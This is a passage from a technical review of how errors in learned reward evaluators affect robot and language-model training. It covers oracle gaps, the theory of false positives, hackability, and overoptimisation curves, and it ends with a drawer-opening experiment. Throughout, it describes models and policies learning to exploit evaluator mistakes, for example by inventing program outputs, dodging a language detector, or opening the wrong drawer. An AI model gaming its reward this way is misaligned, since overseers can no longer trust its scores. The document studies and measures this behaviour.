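The last column of the table gives the oracle gap where a control exists, and otherwise an upper limit on that gap. No policy can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so one that reaches 85 per cent can't be more than 15 points below the oracle, apart from chance variation in the test.

| Evaluator and task | Algorithm and practice | Success before and after | With true or human reward | Gap, in points |
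|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, monkey on towel (real) | DSRL, 6,000 steps | 5% → 50% | 75% | 25 |
| RoboReward, open drawer (real) | DSRL, 6,000 steps | 10% → 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, monkey on towel (real) | DSRL, 6,000 steps | 5% → 10% | 75% | 65 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, open drawer (real) | DSRL, 6,000 steps | 10% → 45% | 90% | 45 |
| LRM progress, manipulation tasks (simulated) | PPO, 768,000 steps | 56% → 59% | 61% | 2 |
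| Robometer, bowl from rack (real) | DSRL, 10,000 steps | 20% → 85% | Not run | At most 15 |
| Robometer, corn and lid (real) | DSRL, 10,000 steps | 20% → 70% | Not run | At most 30 |
| VLAC, average of four tasks (real) | PPO, 200 episodes | About 30% → 88% | Not run | At most 12 |
| LRM progress, average of four tasks (real) | Filtered imitation, 60 recordings per task | 34% → 65% | Not run | At most 35 |
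| VLMeg, 12 simulated and 3 real tasks | DrQ-v2 and HIL-SERL, mostly 300,000 and 30,000 steps | Curves only | Not run | Unknown |

The small gaps occur on short tasks with a visible result, such as an open drawer, and with policies that were already good. Good policies leave small gaps partly because the oracle itself improves them little. If a policy starts at 56 per cent and training with the oracle raises it to 61, an evaluator can leave a gap of more than 5 points only by making the policy worse. A good start probably also helps because a competent robot's attempts resemble the recordings that evaluators are trained on, whereas an untrained robot produces failures that are absent from them. This would explain why several evaluators that improved pretrained policies did poorly when Liu and colleagues used them to train policies from scratch.

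The gap is larger when the evaluator has to judge a fine spatial detail, as with the monkey and the towel, or check more than one step. It reached 22 points on ALVA's two-step household tasks. It may be larger still for RoboReward on Robometer's second task, the corn and lid. If Robometer's imperfect scores could take the robot to 70 per cent there, a true reward could presumably do about as well, which would put RoboReward's gap at around 50 points.

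The table doesn't support a ranking of the evaluators, as RoboReward's results show. RoboReward nearly matched a human scorer on Lee and colleagues' drawer task, reached 55 per cent on Liang and colleagues' bowl task, made Wu and colleagues' policy slightly worse, and failed to train Liu and colleagues' real robot reliably. These experiments differed in robot, starting policy and algorithm. They also used RoboReward differently. It scored whole episodes in one study, supplied a reward every ten steps in another, and also decided when episodes ended in a third.

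All four groups found that their own evaluator trained the best policies. Researchers naturally choose tasks and settings that suit the system they are building, so a comparison run by an evaluator's developers probably overstates its lead, even without any unfairness. Robometer's 85 per cent on a bowl task also can't be compared with RoboReward's 80 per cent on a drawer task.

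## Which of the evaluator's mistakes do the most harm?

An evaluator can make many mistakes and still train a good policy. In its accuracy test, ALVA gave less than full marks to more than a third of the successful attempts, yet the policies that Kim and colleagues trained on its scores reached 77 per cent of oracle performance. A simple formula explains why some errors do little damage, and the cases where the formula fails help identify the harmful ones.

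### Errors that happen at random

Suppose the evaluator accepts a success with probability t and a failure with probability f, whatever the policy did in the attempt. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and the policy's true success rate is p, the expected reward is

t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

A perfect evaluator accepts every success (t = 1) and no failures (f = 0), so the expected reward equals the policy's true success rate, p. If the evaluator instead accepts 80% of successes (t = 0.8) and 30% of failures (f = 0.3), a policy that always fails earns 0.3 on average and one that always succeeds earns 0.8. The gap between them is half what a perfect evaluator would give, but every gain in true success still raises the expected reward. Training goes in the wrong direction only if the evaluator accepts failures more often than successes.

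The best support for this model comes from work on language models. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, applied it to GRPO and calculated that the average advantage of a success over a failure is (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. By their analysis, as long as t − f is positive, the policy ends up as good as it would have with perfect rewards, but training takes longer, about twice as long when t − f is 0.5. They then corrupted the rewards of a language model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a model on programming problems, and its score stayed within 1 percentage point of a run without noise at noise rates of up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent.

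Even when the evaluator's errors are random, false positives mainly hold back weak policies and false negatives mainly hold back strong ones. If a policy almost always fails, most of the variation in its rewards comes from false positives, which hide the few real successes. If it almost always succeeds, most of the variation comes from false negatives. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the share of failures eventually falls as 1/n² over n training steps if the evaluator accepts every success, but only as 1/n if it rejects some.

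### Two cases the formula gets wrong

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* introduces Demo2Reward, a method for rewriting the instruction given to a VLM evaluator. In one of its test tasks, PickPlace-Can, a simulated arm has to move a can from a bin into the right container. The evaluator, Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, gets five frames of an attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.

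To estimate t and f, the researchers took three demonstrations and cut each one off at every time step, which produced many clips of an unfinished task and some of a finished one. A second VLM then receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the evaluator got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it increases

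(1 − f) + 0.01 × t.

Rejecting failures thus counts 100 times as much as accepting successes. An instruction that makes the evaluator reject everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one. The researchers therefore ran ten searches per task, each with 100 rewrites, and kept the best instruction. A search took between 1.5 and 4 hours and did not increase the resources needed to train the robot afterwards.

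The table shows the error rates on the demonstration clips for four simulated tasks.

| Task | Instruction | t | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.739 |
| | Optimised | 68.8% | 0% | 0.688 |
| NutAssembly-Square | Original | 33.3% | 1.4% | 0.319 |
| | Optimised | 6.7% | 0% | 0.067 |
| Assemble-Nut | Original | 0.6% | 5.3% | −0.047 |
| | Optimised | 14.9% | 0% | 0.149 |
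| Stick-Pull | Original | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| | Optimised | 41.3% | 0% | 0.413 |

The optimised instruction trained the better policy on all four tasks. The formula predicts this for Assemble-Nut and Stick-Pull, but the opposite for the other two. If the search had given t and f equal weight, it would have ranked the original PickPlace-Can instruction above the optimised one.

The improvements were often large. On RoboMimic's PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square tasks, policies trained with the original instructions struggled, especially with the can. On four MetaWorld tasks, optimised instructions raised success rates by up to 40 per cent, while policies trained with most of the other evaluators, including RoboReward, hardly ever succeeded. Even with the true reward, success rates on these tasks peaked at only 60 to 80 per cent. Demo2Reward came close to that on one task, pushing a mug under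 a coffee machine.

Demo2Reward used ten demonstrations for a single task in which a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its policy had a success rate 20 per cent higher than that of a policy trained with the original instruction, and roughly equal to that of one trained on the true outcome. There were only three runs per reward, and the "true outcome" was only a check that the robot's hand had reached the right position, so it couldn't detect a badly seated lid.

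Random noise can explain part of the formula's failure. At a true success rate of 20 per cent, (t − f)/σ is 1.50 for the original PickPlace-Can instruction and 2.00 for the optimised one. The original has the higher ratio only when the policy succeeds in more than about 44 per cent of attempts. The researchers didn't use GRPO, but noisy rewards slow other algorithms too. Noise doesn't explain the NutAssembly-Square result, however, because at a success rate of 10 per cent the ratio is 1.52 for the original instruction and only 0.82 for the optimised one.

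A better explanation is that f varies during an attempt. In PickPlace-Can, the VLM tended to report success when the gripper had picked up the can but not yet put it down. The 26.1 per cent is an average over whole demonstrations, and the rate is probably low while the arm is reaching and high once the can is in the air. A policy can learn to end its attempts with the can in the air.

Suppose the robot can lift and hold the can in 95 per cent of attempts but place it in only 60 per cent. If the evaluator accepts every lifted can under the original instruction, holding the can earns an average reward of 0.95 and trying to place it earns about 0.60. Under the optimised instruction, holding earns nothing and trying to place the can earns 0.688 × 0.60, or about 0.41. The optimised instruction therefore makes placing the can the better strategy, even though the evaluator misses nearly a third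 of the successes.

The values of t may also be misleading. The optimised instruction for the can requires the gripper to have let go and stopped moving, and the one for NutAssembly-Square requires it to have stopped touching the nut. A demonstration that ends soon after success has few such frames. In training, episodes always ran to the time limit, which gave the robot time to let go and withdraw, so the true t was probably higher than 68.8 and 6.7 per cent. The zeros for f may be too low, because the researchers measured them on the same clips they had used to choose the instructions.

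### When the reward rises and success never comes

One experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* shows how far f can move. The researchers used the original instruction for Assemble-Nut, in which an arm has to put a nut on a peg, and queried the VLM at every step instead of once per episode. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

On the demonstration clips, this evaluator had accepted only 5.3 per cent of failures. If that rate had stayed the same, a policy that never succeeded would have earned a constant 0.053 per query. The reward could rise only because the policy spent more time in situations that the VLM misjudged. Rewarding the policy at every step probably made this worse.

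A reward curve alone can't reveal this problem. Suppose an evaluator accepts 40 of 100 attempts early in training, 10 of them wrongly, and 60 of 100 later on, 36 of them wrongly. The average reward rises by half while true successes fall from 30 to 24. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete record of every attempt, score and parameter isn't enough to detect false positives if the evaluator's scores are the only information about correctness. Detecting them therefore requires someone to check the true outcome of at least some attempts.

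### Which false positives spread

Some systematic false positives are less harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and added errors to a perfect answer checker. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the models improved for a while and then stopped, because almost every answer soon earned the full reward. The same happened when it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to start with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic.

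When the trigger was "python", performance fell to almost zero. The models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. The harm came from this way of answering, which replaced the calculation, rather than from the word itself.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the behaviour that triggers the error: how common it is before training, and whether attempts containing it are truly better or worse than average. If the behaviour is common and goes with failure, it leads to collapse. If it goes with success, it leads to a plateau, even if it is rare at first. If it is rare and goes with failure, it tends to disappear because real successes outcompete it.

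If this carries over to robots, accepting a lifted can as a success is a fairly mild error. Lifting the can is closer to success than most attempts get, so training should stall at that stage. Accepting a hand that hides the object from the camera is worse, because a policy that learns this trick has no reason to learn to grasp.

The overall false-positive rate doesn't capture this distinction. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject near misses on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the remaining errors pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

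The number of tasks that share an error also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had a different accepted error, false positives made up 2.5 per cent of the accepted answers after training, and true accuracy was 97.4 per cent. When all 64 problems shared the same error, false positives made up 16.0 per cent and true accuracy was 84.0 per cent, although the checker's false-positive rate was identical. With the shared error, false positives ranged from 2 to 56 per cent between runs.

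This happens because one network handles all the problems, so rewarding or rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more or less likely on all of them. A general-purpose robot policy also shares its parameters across instructions. An evaluator that accepts a lifted object for every "put this in that" instruction should therefore do more harm than one that misjudges a single shiny mug, even if the second error is more frequent on that mug. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 points, depending on which errors were left.

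Direct comparisons of false positives and false negatives in embodied agents are rarer. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* corrupted true rewards in simulated worlds and found that false positives lowered the agents' final scores more. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested errors at run time, in a system where a success detector decides when a robot should move on to its next command. An error rate of 10 per cent did no harm. At higher rates, false negatives hurt performance moderately and false positives hurt it drastically, probably because the robot moved on with the job unfinished. But the false negatives in this test were independent, so the next check usually corrected them, whereas a real detector that misses a success may well miss it again a moment later.

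### How trustworthy are ALVA's full marks?

If false positives are the greater danger, ALVA looks like a good evaluator. In Kim and colleagues' accuracy test, its *precision*, the share of attempts with full marks that were real successes, was 99.5 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of real successes that got full marks, was only 63.8 per cent. Many of the missed successes got a 2, typically because the images didn't clearly show the effect of an action.

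Recall is t in the formula, but precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. We can work out the share of test attempts that were successes, b, from ALVA's accuracy of 71.5 per cent. False negatives made up 0.362b of all attempts, and a precision of 99.5 per cent implies that false positives made up about 0.003b. Together these must equal the 28.5 per cent that ALVA got wrong, so b is about 0.78. Because nearly four in five test attempts were successes, ALVA had few opportunities to accept a failure.

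A policy early in training fails far more often, which gives the evaluator more chances to mistake a failure for a success. Kim and colleagues report false-positive rates below 1 per cent in all four rooms. The table holds f at 1 per cent and t at 63.8 per cent and varies only the policy.

| True success rate | Successes with full marks, per 1,000 attempts | Failures with full marks, per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
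|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| 5% | 31.9 | 9.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 127.6 | 8.0 | 94% |
| 50% | 319.0 | 5.0 | 98% |
| 78% | 497.6 | 2.2 | 99.6% |

When the policy succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, nearly a quarter of ALVA's full marks go to failures. At 1 per cent, most do. If these failures have little in common, training can average them out as random noise. But if they all come from one trick, the trick initially earns nearly a third as many full marks as real success at the 5 per cent rate, and more than real success at 1 per cent. The human demonstrations in Kim and colleagues' archive probably reduced this danger.

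Raising the cut-off of an evaluator that outputs a probability makes it count fewer attempts as successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM accepted too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no, and counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This greatly reduced the false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. A higher cut-off also lowers t, and how much that matters depends on the policy.

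### What a missed success costs

A false negative mostly slows learning when a policy often succeeds, because the next success will probably earn the reward, but it can prevent learning altogether when successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and training lasts 200 episodes, as it did for VLAC. With a perfect evaluator, the chance that no success earns a reward is 13 per cent. With ALVA's recall it is 28 per cent, and with the 6.7 per cent recall measured for the optimised NutAssembly-Square instruction it would be 87 per cent. Given the original Stick-Pull instruction, the evaluator rejected every clip, successful or not, so a policy could learn nothing from its score. Demonstrations reduce this risk if they are added to training with the correct reward.

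ALVA's graded scale reduces the harm from missed successes, because a success that gets a 2 still earns something. But half-finished attempts can get a 2 as well. If they always do, and every missed success does too, the average success earns 0.638 × 3 + 0.362 × 2, or about 2.64. Finishing the task then earns only 0.64 points more than leaving it half done, instead of a full point. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such underscoring may slow learning.

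A policy can sometimes learn to avoid an evaluator's false negatives as well as seek its false positives. Egashira and colleagues had their checker reject every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. Training was slower but still worked. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Something similar may happen when an evaluator's definition of success is too narrow. For a MetaWorld task that only requires closing a box, one of Demo2Reward's searches produced an instruction that also required lifting the box off the table. Policies trained with it succeeded about as often as those trained with two other instructions.

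This only works if some way of succeeding still earns the reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that when a checker rejects every correct answer to one type of problem, the model can't improve on that type, however long it trains. If ALVA's large oracle gaps in the living room and bedroom do come from the evaluator failing to detect that a lamp is on, the policy has no way of turning the lamp on that would be easier to detect. False negatives could then limit its final performance in those rooms as well as slow its learning.

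## Why can more optimisation against an imperfect evaluator do harm?

If an evaluator's errors were random, more training would keep improving the policy, but more slowly than with true rewards. However, the evaluator that accepted a can still in the gripper made the same mistake repeatedly, and a policy can learn the behaviour that triggers such a mistake. A simple model of optimisation predicts when this will happen and whether true success will rise or fall in the meantime.

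### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average return under the proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true return.

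Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, is unhackable because a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy always has at least as high a true score. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

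This robot has only eight policies. A neural network that picks actions with certain probabilities has infinitely many, and then almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and a third policy lies 40 per cent of the way from worst to best in true return but 60 per cent of the way by the proxy. Tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best and worst policies gives a mixture that lies at 50 per cent on both scales. Replacing this mixture with the third policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. To rule out such cases, every policy must have the same relative position on both scales. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that already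 score well doesn't remove the problem.

Practically every learned evaluator is hackable by this standard, but a particular training run may never come across the harmful pair, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leaves the true return below that of the reference policy.

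### Low error on the wrong attempts

Even an evaluator that is accurate on its training data can be unsafe to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows theoretically that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low *regret*. Regret is how far the optimised policy falls short of the best one.

Optimisation changes which trajectories occur, so an evaluator's mistake that is too rare to affect its average error can become common during training. This is why the dry-tap attempts in the kitchen example were dangerous. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in language models, where the evaluator learns from the starting policy's outputs but must then score outputs from a policy that grows less like it as training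 continues.

### How optimisation reweights attempts

How far the mix of attempts shifts depends on how hard training pushes. A common way to limit the push is a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the starting policy and q(τ) its probability after training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

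KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/p(τ)).

It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as q concentrates on attempts that used to be rare. Training then maximises

Σ q(τ)F(τ) − (1/β) KL(q‖p),

where F(τ) is the evaluator's score and 1/β is the strength of the penalty. A larger β, the *inverse penalty*, means more optimisation pressure.

This problem has an exact solution. Consider the distribution

q*(τ) = p(τ) exp(βF(τ)) / Z,

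where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for F and substituting the result turns the objective into

(1/β) × (log Z − KL(q‖q*)).

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q = q*. Optimisation therefore multiplies each trajectory's starting probability by exp(score / penalty strength) and rescales. If one attempt scores 0.5 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 2, and by 148 when β is 10. The weights in Kim and colleagues' IQL update have the same form, with advantages in place of scores.

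When β is small, exp(βF) is close to 1 + βF. The share of an outcome c, such as "opened the wrong drawer", then changes from p(c) to about

p(c) × (1 + β(m(c) − m)),

where m(c) is the mean score of attempts with that outcome and m is the mean score of all attempts. Under light optimisation, an outcome therefore grows exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition to explain why language models trained on human preferences agree more often with users' false beliefs. Luo and colleagues apply it to robots.

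A bad outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the average attempt, even if success scores higher still. When most attempts achieve nothing, that average is low.

The relevant average covers only the scores of outcomes that the policy can exchange for the bad one. Suppose a robot always stacks one of two cubes and can learn only which to pick. A wrong stack can then replace only a right stack, so wrong stacks become more common only if the evaluator scores them higher than right ones.

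### Two regimes

A hypothetical robot opens the requested drawer in 17 per cent of attempts, opens a different drawer in 14 per cent, and fails in some other way in 69 per cent. The evaluator gives every success 0.65, every wrong-object failure 0.60 and every other failure 0.18. It sensibly ranks success highest, but successes and wrong-object failures both score above the mean of 0.32, so the rule predicts that both will become more frequent.

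The table shows the shares after reweighting, first with these scores and then with wrong-object failures raised to 0.70.

| Inverse penalty β | Success (wrong object scores 0.60) | Wrong object | Other failure | Success (wrong object scores 0.70) | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 17% | 14% | 69% | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 22% | 48% | 29% | 26% | 45% |
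| 7.5 | 59% | 34% | 7% | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| 20 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0% |

With the original scores, success rises throughout. The share of wrong-object failures also rises, to more than twice its starting value, and falls only once the other failures have nearly disappeared. With fixed scores, an outcome's share grows as long as it scores above the current average, which rises with β. Wrong-object failures therefore stop growing when the average passes 0.60. Stopping training at β = 2 would give a policy that succeeds nearly twice as often as before but also opens the wrong drawer over 50 per cent more often.

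When wrong-object failures score 0.70, the success rate rises to 43 per cent at β = 7.5, then falls to 9 per cent at β = 50, while the average score rises only from 0.65 to 0.70. This is *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true outcome gets worse. At β = 2, the success rates in the two versions are almost the same, at 30 and 29 per cent, so we can't tell from an early rise in success whether more optimisation will eventually lower it.

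The two definitions of hackability give different results for this robot. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, both versions of the evaluator are hackable, because a policy that always opened the wrong drawer would score far higher than the starting policy and never succeed. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, with the starting policy as the reference and success as the true reward, only the second version is hackable, because fully optimising the first leads to success every time.

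Real scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest ones matter most. Suppose that wrong-object failures still average 0.60, but one in ten of them scores 0.87 and the rest score 0.57. At β = 2 the shares hardly differ from those in the first version. At β = 20 success is down to 13 per cent, and at β = 50 it is close to zero, because nearly all the outcomes are now failures that scored 0.87. Shapira and colleagues point out that in language models, too, rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes. Comparing average scores is therefore reliable only under light optimisation.

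### Overoptimisation curves in language models

Language-model researchers measured the rise and fall before anyone had a comparable theory for robots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a large evaluator with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgments of pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a small evaluator and tracked the large evaluator's score, which they called the gold score.

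They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- picking the best of n answers: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the evaluator, and R starts at 0. Both curves rise to a peak, then fall back to 0, where the whole gain is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without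 a separate evaluator.

Larger evaluators gave smaller values of b, so the gold score declined more gently. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

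Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They also show that ordinary random noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of this kind, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy.

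More recent vision-language models can decline in the same way. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The smallest model's reward rose, while a much larger model's ratings of its answers fell by about 1 point out of 10. In several settings, reward hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among answers overall, so training created new failures as well as preserving old ones. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, but 54.9 per cent of its answers were worse than before this training.

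### How accepted errors grow and spread

When an evaluator only accepts or rejects, all accepted attempts get the same score, so under the reweighting formula optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the invented robot's evaluator accepted every success and every wrong-object failure and nothing else, the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures would stay at 17 to 14 however strong the optimisation. The success rate could therefore rise to 55 per cent but no higher. Li and colleagues describe ideal training as a filter that passes on the starting policy's mistakes in their original proportions.

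Actual training differs from this because each update changes parameters that affect many behaviours at once. Moya and colleagues analysed this for a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. If the share of errors among accepted answers grows fast enough, correct answers become rarer even as the verifier accepts a larger share of answers.

Two forces act on the error share. The first always favours errors, and it strengthens as they become more common, because common errors contribute more to each update. The second depends on what the policy has to learn to be accepted. For example, learning to pull a handle makes it easier to open both the right drawer and the wrong one. If it helps more with the wrong drawer, errors increase relative to successes. If it helps more with the right drawer, the second force can outweigh the first.

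The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start can determine whether more optimisation helps or harms. In a simple simulated choice problem by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when errors began as 10 per cent of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30 per cent, and fell from the beginning when they began as 50 per cent. They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, and the model had previously seen both correct solutions and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

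Li and colleagues also confirmed that errors spread between problems in their multiplication experiment because the problems share one network. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

As an approximate rule, an error shared across problems becomes more common if the checker accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the policy's answers overall. If the checker accepts half the occurrences of an error, for example, the error would tend to grow while the policy's acceptance rate is 30 per cent and shrink once that rate reaches 70 per cent. But the rule covers only one of several effects of similar size, and the amount of growth also depends on the size of the updates. When all problems shared the error, one learning rate raised the average share of errors among accepted answers by 3 percentage points, and a learning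 rate three times as high raised it by 60.

A KL penalty resists this drift whether training is adding errors or removing them. When each error was accepted on only one problem, ordinary training nearly eliminated the errors. A strong penalty kept them at their starting share and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. Staying close to the starting policy is safer only if its mistakes are less harmful than those that training would produce.

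### What may not carry over to robots

The reweighting formula can only make existing behaviour more or less common, so an attempt with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high it would score. Reinforcement learning on a robot also produces movements that the starting policy never made, which is why Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first-order description when they train the whole policy. The formula can indicate which current failures will grow, but not which new ones the policy might discover.

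The formula also assumes that training can freely raise or lower the probability of any trajectory. This is nearly true for a language model, which generates every word of its answer. A robot controls its movements, but whether the cube stays on the block also depends on friction and chance. Training can make lucky landings more common only by changing how the robot moves, and it can't change the starting scene. If successes score well partly because they happen in easy scenes with a clear view, their average score overstates how much the policy can gain by pursuing them.

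Gao and colleagues also simplified the problem by taking their gold score from another neural network of the same family as the evaluators under test, whereas a real robot's success depends on physical facts that its camera may miss. The general shape of their curves probably carries over, because the reweighting formula produces a rise and fall without relying on any property of language. There is no similar reason to expect the constants a and b to carry over, so a roboticist can't use them to decide when to stop optimising.

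The theories of growing errors assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, whereas ALVA gave less than the full score to over a third of successes. Li and colleagues' experiment uses a network with about 100,000 parameters, and a shared error there is the same two digits on every problem. Deciding when two robot failures count as the same is harder. Opening the wrong drawer and picking up the wrong cup look different on camera, but both could come from a policy that ignores which object the instruction names.

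## What happened when robots were trained on flawed evaluators?

The best-documented failure from training on a flawed evaluator is that the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Earlier robot studies showed cruder failures, or found errors in the evaluator without measuring how those errors affected the policy.

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm to push two objects into a goal region together instead of one at a time. One of their evaluators was a small image network trained on 150 video rankings produced by a program that knew the true reward. After 350 epochs, the policy earned high scores from this evaluator, but its true success rate was still close to zero. A policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm reached about 70 per cent, so the task was learnable and the failure came from the evaluator. Maps of the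 network's attention showed that it relied heavily on the background and the robot's arm. Doubling the number of rankings helped only slightly.

A few test episodes with a trusted measurement would expose a failure like that. A problem is harder to notice when the success rate rises, as it did with RoboReward in Liang and colleagues' bowl experiment. During training, RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives. On the corn-and-pot task, RoboReward often accepted corn that had landed near the pot, and the trained policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

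These results made Robometer look safe, but they didn't show whether RoboReward's errors had made wrong-object failures more common. Showing that would require counting such failures before and after training and comparing the counts with those of a policy trained on the true outcome.

### The drawer experiment

In *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on flawed evaluators. The arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

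The starting policy, a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues used PPO to train all 252 million parameters of the network that turns noise into movements, treating each of its five denoising passes as a separate decision. Robometer stayed frozen and evaluated eight images from each episode. Its estimated probability of success was the only reward, given at the end of the episode. The control runs used the true terminal reward described earlier, and every run had 40 iterations of 126 episodes.

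The simulator's state, which Robometer never received, determined how each test attempt was classified. The table shows changes in percentage points on 512 shared test seeds. The last column also includes successes in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
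| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Training with Robometer as the reward made the robot much more likely to open the right drawer, but it also increased failures from opening the wrong one by about the same amount. Training on true completion raised success more and left these wrong-object failures almost unchanged. Wrong-object failures rose by between 9.2 and 13.5 points in every Robometer run and changed by between −0.4 and 4.1 points in every control run. These ranges don't overlap, so the permutation test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.008. The three later runs per reward gave a similar result.

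The success column overstates the improvement from Robometer. Across all eight runs per reward, the robot also opened the upper drawer in about half of the extra successes with Robometer. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and by 10.8 points with true completion as the reward.

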